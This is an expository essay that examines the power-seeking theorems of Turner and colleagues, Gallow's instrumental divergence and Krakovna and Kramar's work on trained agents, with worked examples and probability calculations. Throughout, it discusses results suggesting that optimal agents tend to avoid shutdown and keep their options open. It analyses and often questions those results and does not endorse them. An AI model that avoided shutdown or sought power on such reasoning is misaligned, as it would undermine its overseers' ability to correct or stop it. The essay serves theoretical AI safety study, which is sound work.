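# What "optimal for most reward functions" implies for an agent that does not know its goals

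## What does it mean to be optimal for most reward functions?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which actions suit a wide range of goals. They concern agents that act optimally, which means that each agent achieves its own goal as well as the environment allows. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at NeurIPS in 2021) that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping a range of options available is optimal for most goals.

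The agents in the theorems already know their goals, and the theorems compare how many of them would go one way and how many the other. They do not show that an agent that doesn't know its goal should take the action that is best for most of the goals it might have, though the result can look like advice to do so, much as one might bet on the colour that fills most of an urn. Alexander Turner, the paper's first author, warned readers of his informal companion essay, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, that it was not a guide to when they should seek power for their own goals. An AI that learns its objective only later is a separate problem, which Turner (2022) covers in a separate chapter of his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

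The idea predates its mathematical treatment. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown and try to acquire resources unless its builders took special precautions. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless explicitly counteracted. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The thesis relies heavily on the inference that agents will pursue these aims because they are useful. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), many later statements of the thesis assert only that such aims help, and then assume or argue that agents will pursue them.

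Turner and his co-authors replaced the phrase "a wide range of goals" with a count. Understanding what they counted requires some knowledge of the underlying model.

### States, policies and rewards

The model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which is standard in reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. In Pac-Man, for instance, the state is the whole game screen.

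A policy specifies which action to take in each state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The theorems hold the environment fixed and let the reward function vary. In the same maze, for example, eating fruit can be optimal under one reward function and running into a ghost can be optimal under another.

To total reward over time, the agent multiplies reward one step later by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, reward two steps later by γ², and so on. At γ = 1/2, a reward two steps away counts for a quarter of the same reward now. The optimal value of a state is the discounted total from that state under the best available policy. At γ = 1 the total generally has no finite value, so the theorems for that case compare average reward per step over an endless run. Rewards received only once or twice don't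 affect that average. If the agent finishes in a terminal state, which is a state it can never leave, its average reward is the reward of that state.

### The fork

A very small environment is enough to show how the counting works. From the start, the agent can go left to a terminal state A, or right to a junction J. At J it has to choose between two further terminal states, B and C. (Turner's companion essay has the same layout, with candy on one side and, after a wait, a choice between chocolate and a hug on the other.)

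With average reward, only A, B and C matter, because the agent passes through the start and J once each; at lower discount rates the reward at J would enter the comparison too. Left is optimal if A has the highest reward of the three, and right is optimal if B or C has it. Here are the values 0, 1 and 2 in every possible order:

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
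| 2 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | left |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | right, then B |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | right, then B |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | right, then C |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | right, then C |

Going right is optimal in four of the six cases, and going left in the other two. In the top two rows, however, going right would cut the agent's average reward from 2 to 1.

Listing the cases works for three numbers. To cover all reward functions at once, Turner and colleagues use a swap. If a reward function strictly favours left, A's reward exceeds both B's and C's. Exchanging the rewards of A and B gives B the highest reward, so going right and settling in B is now best. The swap therefore turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right.

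The swap also never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because applying it a second time restores the original. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

The argument does not work in reverse. In the last row of the table, the rewards are 0 at A, 1 at B and 2 at C. Exchanging the rewards at A and B gives 1, 0 and 2, and right is still optimal because C still has the highest reward.

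On its own, swapping A and B shows only that right wins in at least as many cases as left. That swap accounts for two of the four cases in which right wins, and swapping A and C accounts for the other two. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) generalizes this into a theorem. If n permutations each turn every case of one kind into a case of a second kind, and the results are all different, then the second kind is at least n times as common as the first. The paper's example is a Pac-Man position with a ghost on one side and two pieces of fruit on the other. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and the fruit side again wins in four of them.

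According to their paper, an agent can show this tendency without being optimal or even having a goal. A procedure that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random lands on fruit two times in three, and it satisfies their definition of a tendency just as the optimiser does, though a procedure that picks the ghost whatever its settings does not. The random picker and the optimiser have in common here only that two of the outcomes are fruit and one is the ghost. That seems a weak basis for advising an agent unsure of its goal.

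### Orbits and the word "most"

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most", in the ordinary sense of "more than half", has no meaning until someone says how to measure the set. Turner and colleagues get around this by dividing the set into finite pieces and counting within each piece.

Each piece is an orbit. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that can be made by permuting its rewards among the states.

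The permutations cover all the states, including those the agent only passes through. The fork has five states, so a reward function with five different values has an orbit of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 members. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to assign values to the start and J. Each leaves three values, which can be arranged over A, B and C in six orders. Under average reward, going right is optimal for four of those six orders, and so for 80 of the orbit's 120 members.

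Repeated reward values make orbits smaller and introduce ties. If one state has a reward of 1 and the other four have 0, the orbit has five members. One member has the 1 at A, so going left is optimal. Two have it at B or C, so going right is optimal. The other two have it at the start or at J, so every terminal state has a reward of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer either direction.

An action is optimal for most reward functions, compared with a rival action, if in every orbit at least as many members strictly favour it as strictly favour the rival. More generally, let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the reward function R, such as indicators of whether right is optimal and whether left is. Then f₁ is at least f₂ "for most" reward functions if, for every R,

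|{R′ in the orbit of R : f₁(R′) > f₂(R′)}| ≥ |{R′ in the orbit of R : f₁(R′) < f₂(R′)}|,

where the bars stand for the number of members in a set. The definition in the paper is a little broader still, since it permutes whole probability distributions over reward functions. A single known reward function is then the special case of a distribution with all its probability in one place.

This is an odd sense of "most", strong in one respect and weak in another. It is strong because the inequality must hold in every orbit, so no list of rewards, however chosen, has an orbit that violates it. It is weak because an even split satisfies it. If two actions are mirror images of each other, each is optimal "for most" reward functions compared with the other. Ties are not counted, so an orbit of a hundred members with 98 ties and one member favouring each action would also pass. To rule out such cases,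 the theorems add that the converse inequality fails when the favoured action offers something extra. Each member of an orbit also counts once, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

For some distributions, the counting reduces to ordinary probability. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The orbit then has only one member, so the inequality must hold for that member. In the fork, if the distribution is continuous, ties have probability zero, so A has the highest reward with probability 1/3 and right is optimal with probability 2/3.

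### The theorems

The swap works because exchanging two state labels turns the futures available after going left into part of those available after going right. Turner and colleagues say that one set of available futures contains a copy of another if relabelling states can turn the second set into part of the first. The relabelling may exchange some states in pairs and leave others unchanged. Their main results use different definitions of a future.

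Under Proposition 6.9, keeping options open tends to be optimal at every discount rate from 0 to 1. A future is a complete record of how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. Suppose that the futures available after one action contain a copy of those available after a rival action. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these two actions, or an equivalent of one, from its current state. Then the action with the larger set of futures is optimal for most reward functions. If that action also offers a future outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse claim, that the rival action is optimal for most reward functions, fails at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. The paper's example is a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Immediately breaking the vase strictly reduces what the robot can do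 later, so optimal policies should tend to avoid it.

The fork does not meet this condition. If the agent goes left, it is in A from the first step onwards, but if it goes right, it spends one step at J before reaching B or C. Exchanging labels cannot turn a path with one state after the start into a path with two. If the agent could stay at J, the condition would hold, because exchanging A and J would turn "A forever" into "J forever", which the agent could achieve by going right.

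Theorem 6.13 applies to more environments because it considers only the agent's long-run behaviour. It concerns average reward, and a future is now a long-run outcome, meaning the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the limit. The theorem applies when one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another and the two sets share no states with any remaining outcome that could be uniquely best. Then, for most reward functions, policies that maximise average reward end up in the larger set rather than the smaller. In the fork, the larger set is {B, C}, the smaller is {A}, and no outcomes remain outside them. Swapping A with B carries {A} into {B, C}, but {A} cannot contain a copy of {B, C} because C is left over. The theorem does not specify how the agent reaches its long-run outcome, but in the fork that outcome determines the first move.

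Corollary 6.14 applies the same reasoning to any single state in which the agent can stay for ever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, then for most reward functions, maximising average reward means ending up somewhere other than the first state. If it can also reach a third, the converse does not hold: it is not true that for most reward functions, maximising average reward means ending up in the first state.

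The result about shutdown follows from this corollary. A model of an agent's task often represents shutdown as a terminal state, so an agent that enters it can never reach another resting place. Average-optimal policies tend to end up in other resting places, so they tend to avoid ever entering shutdown. This conclusion depends on shutdown being terminal. A robot can stop in the middle of a room and then move on, so the corollary implies only that it tends not to stay there forever. In Pac-Man, dying at once leads to one "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it average-optimal not to die at once, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

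Researchers disagree about how much this establishes about real systems. Turner and colleagues point out that designers try to specify good reward functions rather than arbitrary ones, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that results which rest on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to a thesis as broad as Bostrom's. Turner later became much more critical. In a 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called the essay "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because he had come to think that it misrepresents the role of reward in training. His objection is to applying the theorems to trained systems. It doesn't challenge the proofs or answer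 the question about an agent that is unsure of its goal.

### POWER

So far, seeking power has mostly meant keeping more outcomes within reach. Turner and colleagues also define a numerical measure of power, which they write as POWER to distinguish it from the everyday notion. The POWER of a state is roughly how well an agent can do from that state, averaged over many possible goals.

Draw a reward function R from some distribution. Work out the optimal value V*(s, γ) that an agent with this reward function can get from the state s, and average over the draws. Two corrections follow. The agent has no control over the reward of the state it already occupies, so one subtracts R(s). And a discounted total grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so one multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ to turn the total into an average per step:

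POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E stands for the average over the distribution of reward functions. The agent optimises inside the average: for each draw, it acts on the reward function it actually has.

Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In a terminal state, the agent collects R(s) forever, so the optimal value is R(s)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(s) leaves γR(s)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the scaling factor (1 − γ)/γ gives R(s), which averages 1/2. The POWER of a terminal state is therefore 1/2 at every discount rate.

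Now suppose the agent can either stay in its current state or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. With these two resting places, it gets the higher of two independent uniform draws. The higher draw has probability density 2x and therefore an average of 2/3, which is the POWER of the current state. With n resting places, each either the current state or one step away, the same calculation gives n/(n + 1).

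An option adds less POWER if the agent cannot stay in it. The paper includes a state where the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state, from which it must return immediately. The first state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Under uniform rewards, A in the fork has a POWER of 1/2, while J has 2/3 because an agent at J can settle in whichever of B and C is better. Going right therefore seeks more POWER than going left.

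The POWER of J and the probability that right is optimal are both 2/3, but this is a coincidence of the uniform distribution. Suppose instead that each reward is x², where x is a uniform draw. POWER depends on the size of the rewards, so it changes. The POWER of A becomes the average of x², which is 1/3, and the POWER of J becomes the average of x² under the density 2x, which is 1/2. Right is still optimal with probability 2/3, because this probability depends only on the order of the rewards, and squaring positive numbers does not change their order.

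An action can lead to a state with more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal, so optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three long-run outcomes, and a second action leads to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the POWER of these states is 3/4 and 2/3, respectively. Yet the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, and the second with probability 2/3. The first action is a longer route to the two outcomes that both can reach, so it is optimal only if the third outcome is the best.

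## Which goals are counted, and with what weights?

The probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 in that last example assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Early versions of the theorems needed this assumption throughout. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an earlier draft of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, allowed the shared distribution to be any continuous distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1.

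This makes the counting easy. Suppose that every path ends in a state where the agent stays for good, and that the discount rate is close enough to 1. Each of these final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that an optimal agent ends up in a given group of them is the size of the group divided by the total number. The draft applies this rule to a small grid from a standard AI textbook, which has eleven final states, one of them representing shutdown. For 10/11 of reward functions, a sufficiently patient agent avoids shutdown.

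The results depend heavily on the assumption that rewards have the same distribution in every state. Without it, according to the draft, "we could not prove much of interest", because someone could tailor a distribution to make any part of the environment attractive. In the fork, for example, if a distribution nearly always puts the largest reward at A, going left is nearly always optimal.

### From counts to probabilities

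In their published theorems, Turner and colleagues address the problem of tailored distributions by counting the rearrangements of each distribution as well. They give the members of an orbit equal weight but put no weights on the orbits themselves, because an inequality that holds in every orbit does not require adding counts across orbits.

Calculating a probability requires a prior over reward functions. The easiest case is an exchangeable prior, which stays the same when the states are permuted. It gives all members of an orbit equal probability. If at least as many members of every orbit favour right as favour left, then right is at least as likely as left to be the better move, however the prior divides its weight between orbits.

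Suppose, for example, that an agent gives half its credence to orbits in which all five states of the fork have different rewards, and half to the orbit in which one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. With average reward, right is strictly better in 2/3 of the members of each orbit of the first kind and in 2/5 of the members of the second orbit. The probability that right is strictly better is therefore (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 2/5) = 8/15. For left it is (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/5) = 4/15, and the probability of a tie is 3/15. A different division of credence would change these numbers but could not make left more likely than right to be strictly better.

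Rewards can be dependent under an exchangeable prior. For example, an agent might be certain that exactly one of the five states has a reward of 1, but have no idea which. Learning that A lacks the reward would then raise the probability that each of the other states has it. The early draft's assumption excludes this agent, but the orbit theorems apply to it.

A lopsided prior is another matter. Let the rewards at A, B and C be 0, 1 and 2 in some order, and let an agent have credence 0.6 that A is the best of the three. It divides the other 0.4 equally between B and C, and it has no view about the order of the two lower rewards. Right is optimal only if B or C is best, so its probability is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Permuting the three terminal states turns this prior into two others:

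| State the prior favours | A is best | B is best | C is best | Right is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Two of the three priors make right more likely to be optimal than left, as the theorem requires. But the agent holds only the prior in the top row, and its opinions aren't shown to be wrong by the fact that two rearrangements of them would favour right. In the fork, left is more likely to be optimal whenever the agent's credence that A is best exceeds 1/2.

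Unequal weights can also favour keeping options open. The 2019 draft considers the possibility that power-seeking is rarely optimal under more plausible distributions of goals, but suggests this is probably false. Its examples are rewarding an agent each time it cleans a room, makes coffee or creates a vaccine for a deadly virus, none of which a deactivated agent can do. These examples are persuasive up to a point, but their support for the conclusion comes from the content of the goals, and counting permutations adds nothing to it.

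### Gallow's one-shot decisions

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow starts with a probability distribution over goals instead of an orbit. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown to us, and represents each set of desires as a utility function over possible worlds, which assigns a number to every way the world might turn out. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many utility functions favour one act and infinitely many favour the other (Proposition 1), so counting them does not show that most favour either act.

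Gallow's distribution has to meet three conditions. Every world has the same expected utility, μ. The distribution for each world is symmetric, so a utility of μ + x is as likely as one of μ − x. And the utilities of different worlds are independent, so learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives no information about the rest. In the appendix, he also assumes that the distributions are continuous, which rules out ties between acts where he needs to. He is motivated by Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an intelligent agent could have any final goals. If intelligence favours no particular desires, Gallow reasons, then a distribution over the desires of an agent that nobody has carefully designed shouldn't favour any either.

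Gallow's conditions differ from exchangeability. They allow one world's possible utilities to vary much more than another's, as long as both distributions are symmetric around μ. An exchangeable prior gives every world the same spread, but it allows the distributions to be lopsided and the utilities of different worlds to be dependent.

Proposition 3 then states that, for any two acts X and Y in a one-shot decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer X to Y as to prefer Y to X, however complicated their consequences. The proof in the appendix uses characteristic functions, but the idea can be seen by replacing every utility μ + x with its reflection, μ − x. Symmetry and independence ensure that the reflected utility function is just as probable as the original, and reflection reverses every preference between acts. Turner and colleagues' swaps, by contrast, can turn a preference for left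 into a preference for right, but there may not be enough swaps to do the reverse.

The two results are compatible. The fork offers three complete plans: go left to A, go right and then to B, or go right and then to C. By Proposition 3, the plan that ends in A has an even chance of being better than the plan that ends in B, and the same chance of being better than the plan that ends in C. Going right is more often optimal because it is the first move of two plans, and an agent that knows its goal can carry out the better one.

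Now suppose a coin toss replaces the agent's choice at J. Going right is then worth the average of the rewards at B and C. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, left is better if A has 2, the two moves are equal if A has 1, and right is better if A has 0. Each case covers two of the six possible orders, so going right is no longer better in most of them, although B and C are both still reachable.

This result depends a good deal on symmetry. Suppose that, in the coin-toss example, A, B and C each independently have a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Left is better if A has 1 and B and C do not both have 1, which has probability 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. Right is better if A has 0 and at least one of the others has 1, which has probability 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171. If instead rewards of 0 have probability 0.1 and rewards of 1 have probability 0.9, the two results are swapped. So an agent that expects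 high rewards to be rare will find the toss better than A more often than worse, and an agent that expects low rewards to be rare will find the reverse. Proposition 3 fails in both cases, even though the rewards are independent and have equal means.

### Three or more acts

Three acts can each have an even chance of beating either of the others without being equally likely to be the best. To show why, Gallow also assumes that every world's utility has the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. He considers "grand-world" decisions, in which a description of a world includes Sia's choice, so no two acts can lead to the same world. The expected utilities of different acts are then independent.

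Sia's expected utility for an act X is the average of her utilities for the worlds that X might bring about, weighted by their probabilities P(W). Across the possible goals, this quantity has a standard deviation of σ‖P‖, where

‖P‖ = √(sum of P(W)² over all worlds W).

If an act leads to one world for certain, ‖P‖ is 1. An even chance of two worlds gives 1/√2, or about 0.71, and an even chance of four gives 1/2. An act with more possible results has a narrower spread because strong likes and dislikes of different results partly cancel out.

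According to Proposition 4, an act with a more certain result is more likely to have the highest expected utility. It is also more likely to be the worst act available, because its expected utility has a wider spread and so falls at the extremes more often. In Gallow's example, the expected utilities of three acts follow bell curves of different widths, and the acts' probabilities of being chosen are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, from widest to narrowest.

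An act with one certain result, an act with an even chance of two results and an act with an even chance of four reproduce these figures. For three independent normal variables with a common mean and standard deviations s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability that the first is the largest is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, where ρ = s₁² / √((s₁² + s₂²)(s₁² + s₃²)).

Setting the standard deviations to 1, 1/√2 and 1/2 gives 0.380 for the certain act. Swapping the roles of the acts gives 0.328 for the act with two possible results and 0.292 for the act with four. The bias is modest given how much the acts differ in what they leave to chance.

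It isn't obviously a bias towards power, either. Gallow points out that Sia might leave more to chance by improving her own cognition, since she can't know beforehand what she would choose afterwards. Even the most likely choice can also be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion may favour 500,000,000 over 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick 500,000,000.

Without assuming normal distributions, Proposition 5 gives a minimum probability for each act. In a grand-world decision with n acts, Sia chooses any given act with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. To be chosen, an act must have higher expected utility than the n − 1 other acts, and it has an even chance against each. Beating one suggests that its expected utility is high, which makes it no less likely to beat the next, so the probability of beating them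 all is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The probability is close to this minimum if the act's results are so diffuse that its expected utility is almost always near μ, because the act is then best only when all the others fall below μ.

The same reasoning limits what Gallow's conditions imply about the fork. The probability that A is best is at least 1/4. It is at most 1/2, because A cannot beat both B and C more often than it beats B alone. Going right is therefore optimal with a probability somewhere between 1/2 and 3/4, depending on how widely the possible utilities of A, B and C spread. If all three have the same distribution, the probability is 2/3 again. (For decisions with several stages, Gallow does find a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, by an argument that depends on how Sia plans.)

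### The principle of indifference

Equal weights within an orbit and Gallow's equal means are both appealing because it seems arbitrary to treat goals differently without a reason to expect one more than another. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. Turner and colleagues come close to invoking it when they write that "in the absence of prior information" one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking, in environments that meet the conditions of their theorems.

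A long-standing objection is that the principle gives different answers for different lists of possibilities. An agent in the fork might treat the three terminal states as equally likely to be best, and conclude that right is optimal with probability 2/3. Or it might treat "left is optimal" and "right is optimal" as equally likely, and conclude that the probability is 1/2. Counting by states also depends on a choice made by whoever built the model, though it looks more natural because the model comes with a list of states. Splitting one state into two would change the answer.

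The choice of scale raises a similar difficulty. An agent that knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 could spread its credence evenly over the reward or over its square root. This choice makes no difference in the ordinary fork with average reward, where only the order of the rewards matters, but it does when a coin toss replaces the choice at J. If credence is spread evenly over the reward, left is better than the toss with probability 1/2, by Gallow's symmetry argument.

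If the agent spreads its credence evenly over the square root of each reward, the rewards are a², b² and c², where a, b and c are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Left is better if a exceeds √((b² + c²)/2). Since a is uniform, the probability of this is 1 minus the average of that expression. The average of √(b² + c²) is the average distance from a corner of a unit square to a random point inside it, about 0.765. Dividing by √2 gives 0.541, so left is better with probability 0.459. The agent's ignorance of its goals does not determine the scale on which it should spread its credence evenly.

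Because orbits are finite, they avoid a problem with treating all possible goals as equally likely. If rewards can be any real number, there is no uniform probability distribution over them, because equal positive weights on every interval of length 1 would add up to more than 1. Indifference within an orbit is therefore a more modest assumption than indifference over all possible goals.

This is still a demanding kind of ignorance, because the agent must have no information that connects rewards with particular states. In an abstract diagram, the labels A, B and C carry no such information. But if A is a room full of candy and B is a locked cupboard, an agent that knows what the labels mean probably has some evidence about which is better, so swapping their rewards would change its credences.

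Some philosophers would go further and deny that complete ignorance calls for a single probability. They think an agent with no evidence should keep a range of priors open. If one prior in that range makes A almost certainly the best state and another makes it almost certainly not the best, the probability that right is optimal could be nearly anything, and the equal split is just one prior in the range.

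### Weighting by simplicity

A familiar alternative to equal weights gives simpler goals a higher prior probability. Suppose every goal has a description in a fixed binary language, and each extra digit halves the goal's weight. The goals "reach A", "reach B" and "reach C" each give a reward of 1 in the named state and 0 in the others. If their descriptions are equally long, right is optimal with probability 2/3. If A's description is one digit shorter than the others, the weights are 2, 1 and 1, and the probability falls to 1/2. If it is two digits shorter, the weights are 4, 1 and 1, and the probability falls to 1/3.

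Adding more terminal states on the right may not restore the majority. Suppose that no description is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where one ends. Suppose also that a description with k digits has weight 1/2ᵏ. By a standard result in coding theory, the weights then add up to at most 1. If "reach A" has a two-digit description, its weight is 1/4, so its share of the total is at least 1/4 however many other states there are. Under equal weights, a hundred terminal states on the right would reduce A's share to 1/101.

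Simplicity is also partly arbitrary, because the language determines which descriptions are short. If B or C had the description that is two digits shorter, the probability that right is optimal would be 5/6, so two of the three ways of assigning the short description favour right over left. This is the same orbit count, applied to languages. But an agent that uses one particular language has no obvious reason to care about the other assignments.

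### Goals that fit the training

Training provides more specific evidence about goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to extend the counting argument to agents shaped by training. They assume that such an agent acquires a goal that can be treated as a reward function. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal, and assume that training selects one of these at random, with equal probability.

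Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the training equally well. When testers put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns an agent in a new situation where one action leads to shutdown. From this situation, the agent can reach only states it never visited in training. All rewards are zero or positive, and the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, not forever as in the average-reward theorems. Suppose that shutdown is optimal under some reward function, and consider another state that the agent could visit repeatedly. If the discounted number of visits is greater than 1, shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is at least as high as that state's. Swapping the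 two rewards lets the agent collect the higher one repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

The discounted number of visits grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If the agent first reaches a state on its third step and can then stay there, that state qualifies once γ² / (1 − γ) exceeds 1, which happens when γ is above about 0.62. If n states qualify, there are n different exchanges, and Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem implies that at least n times as many goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour choosing it. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals with a strict preference favour avoiding it.

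For the theorem to apply, exchanging rewards among the unvisited states must always keep a goal in the training-compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar reason that it does, because the exchange leaves the rewards the agent received in training unchanged. That seems to need a further condition. If the agent always walked past a certain door in training and an exchange puts a large reward behind it, walking past is no longer optimal, so the new reward function is not training-compatible. The listed assumptions prevent the agent from returning to training states from the new situation, but they don't prevent an action it rejected in training from leading to an unvisited state.

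The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely is harder to defend. Krakovna and Kramar list it among their simplifying assumptions, and the CoinRun result gives some reason to doubt it. Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level both fitted the training, yet the agent behaved as if its goal were to reach the end. Something about the training or the agent favoured that goal, and counting compatible goals doesn't capture it.

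The separation between training states and new ones matters just as much. Suppose that an agent in the fork has learned from training that A has a higher reward than B, but has learned nothing about C. Of the six ways to assign rewards of 0, 1 and 2 to the three states, three give A a higher reward than B. Left is optimal in two of those, and right is optimal in the one where C has 2. Knowing how A compares with B therefore lowers the probability that right is optimal from 2/3 to 1/3. In general, if there are n terminal states on the right and the agent knows that A has a higher reward than m of them, the probability that A is best overall rises from 1/(n + 1) to (m + 1)/(n + 1). With ten states on the right, left is more likely than right to be optimal once the agent knows that A has a higher reward than five of them.

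Much of the dispute over trained systems is therefore about how much training reveals about new situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that the well-known failures involve very simple agents, such as one that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. According to the paper, a language model trained on text from nearly every field has far fewer unfamiliar situations in which to fail this way. As evidence, it reports that GPT-4o, when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The point about the breadth of training is fair, and it counts against assuming that every future state is new. GPT-4o's answer is much weaker evidence, since a model can describe the right goal in conversation without pursuing it when it acts.

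## How much depends on the environment's symmetries and on how its states are drawn?

Even for an agent with no evidence about its goals, the number of reward functions for which an action is optimal depends on the environment. In the fork, going right is optimal for more reward functions because swapping A and B turns the future on the left into one of the futures on the right. Many environments allow no such swap, and a modeller can create or remove one by listing the states of the same environment differently.

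### What counts as a copy

In Proposition 6.9, one action's futures contain a copy of another's if swapping some pairs of state labels turns each of the second action's futures into one of the first's. The same swaps must work for all of those futures and at every discount rate.

The main example in Turner and colleagues is in effect a small building. The agent can enter a left-hand room, a right-hand room or a shutdown state, and it can never come back. Each room has an entrance, an upper corner and a lower corner. The agent can stay in any corner except the upper left one, which it has to leave as soon as it arrives. Swapping the two entrances, the two upper corners and the two lower corners turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right. The agent can also stay in the upper right corner, which has no counterpart on the left, so entering the right-hand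 room is optimal for most reward functions compared with entering the left-hand one.

The relabelling has to consist of exchanges because the argument uses it in both directions. Suppose a reward function favours the smaller side. Moving the rewards along with the labels gives the larger side a future as good as the smaller side's best one was. The argument also needs every future on the smaller side to be worth less than that after the move. Each of those futures is now worth what its reverse relabelling was worth before. An exchange is its own reverse, so the reverse relabelling is a future on the larger side, and by assumption those were all worse than the smaller side's best. A rotation that sends A to B, B to C and C to A is not its own reverse, so its reverse might not take the smaller side's futures to the larger side.

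Two gambles show how this can go wrong:

| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second gamble | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Rotating the labels turns the first gamble into the second, and rotating them back reverses the change. If rotations were allowed, each gamble would contain a copy of the other, and every orbit would have to split evenly between them. But when one outcome has a reward of 1 and the other two have 0, the second gamble is better in two of the three cases, with the reward at B or C, and the first is better only with the reward at A.

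### Interference from other options

A copy is not enough if some third option passes through the same states. Suppose the agent can go left to a terminal state A, or right to B. It can stay at B or visit C, but from C it must return to B at once. It can spend all its time at A, spend all its time at B, or alternate between B and C, which is worth the average of their rewards. Exchanging A and B turns staying at A into staying at B, so one might expect staying at B to be best at least as often. With rewards of 0, 2 and 3, it isn't:

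| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Best long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | stay at A |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | stay at A |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | stay at A |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | stay at B |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | stay at B |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | alternate between B and C |

Staying at A is best in three cases and staying at B in only two. When A has 2, B has 0 and C has 3, exchanging the rewards of A and B makes B better than A, but it makes alternating better than both. Theorem 6.13 excludes the comparison of A with B by requiring that the two sets of outcomes share no states with any remaining outcome that could be uniquely best. Comparing A with everything on the right meets this requirement, and each side is then best in three cases. With rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the right is best in four.

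Proposition 6.9 has a similar safeguard, requiring that the agent be able to reach the states on either side only through the two actions being compared or their equivalents.

Return trips cause a different problem. Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two doors. One leads to an alcove, from which the agent can come back. The other leads one way to a landing, where a staircase leads one way down to a cellar. The agent can stay in any of the four places. From the landing, it can stay or go down to the cellar. If we swap the landing with the alcove and the cellar with the hall, these two futures become staying in the alcove and returning to the hall, both of which are available from the alcove. The alcove also offers more options, since the agent can go back to the hall and take the other door.

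Yet going to the landing is optimal more often. If the four rewards differ and the discount rate is close enough to 1, the agent goes straight to the best place and stays there. The alcove is best in a quarter of cases, and either the landing or the cellar is best in half.

Such two-state cycles don't refute the theorem, though early readers wondered whether they did. Proposition 6.9 compares complete records starting from the current state. Every record here starts in the hall, so the exchange has to leave the hall in place. Exchanging only the landing and the alcove turns "hall, landing, then the cellar for ever" into "hall, alcove, then the cellar for ever", which is impossible because the alcove has no door to the cellar. The proposition therefore doesn't apply. A separate result in the paper does imply that the alcove has at least as much POWER as the landing for most distributions of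 reward functions.

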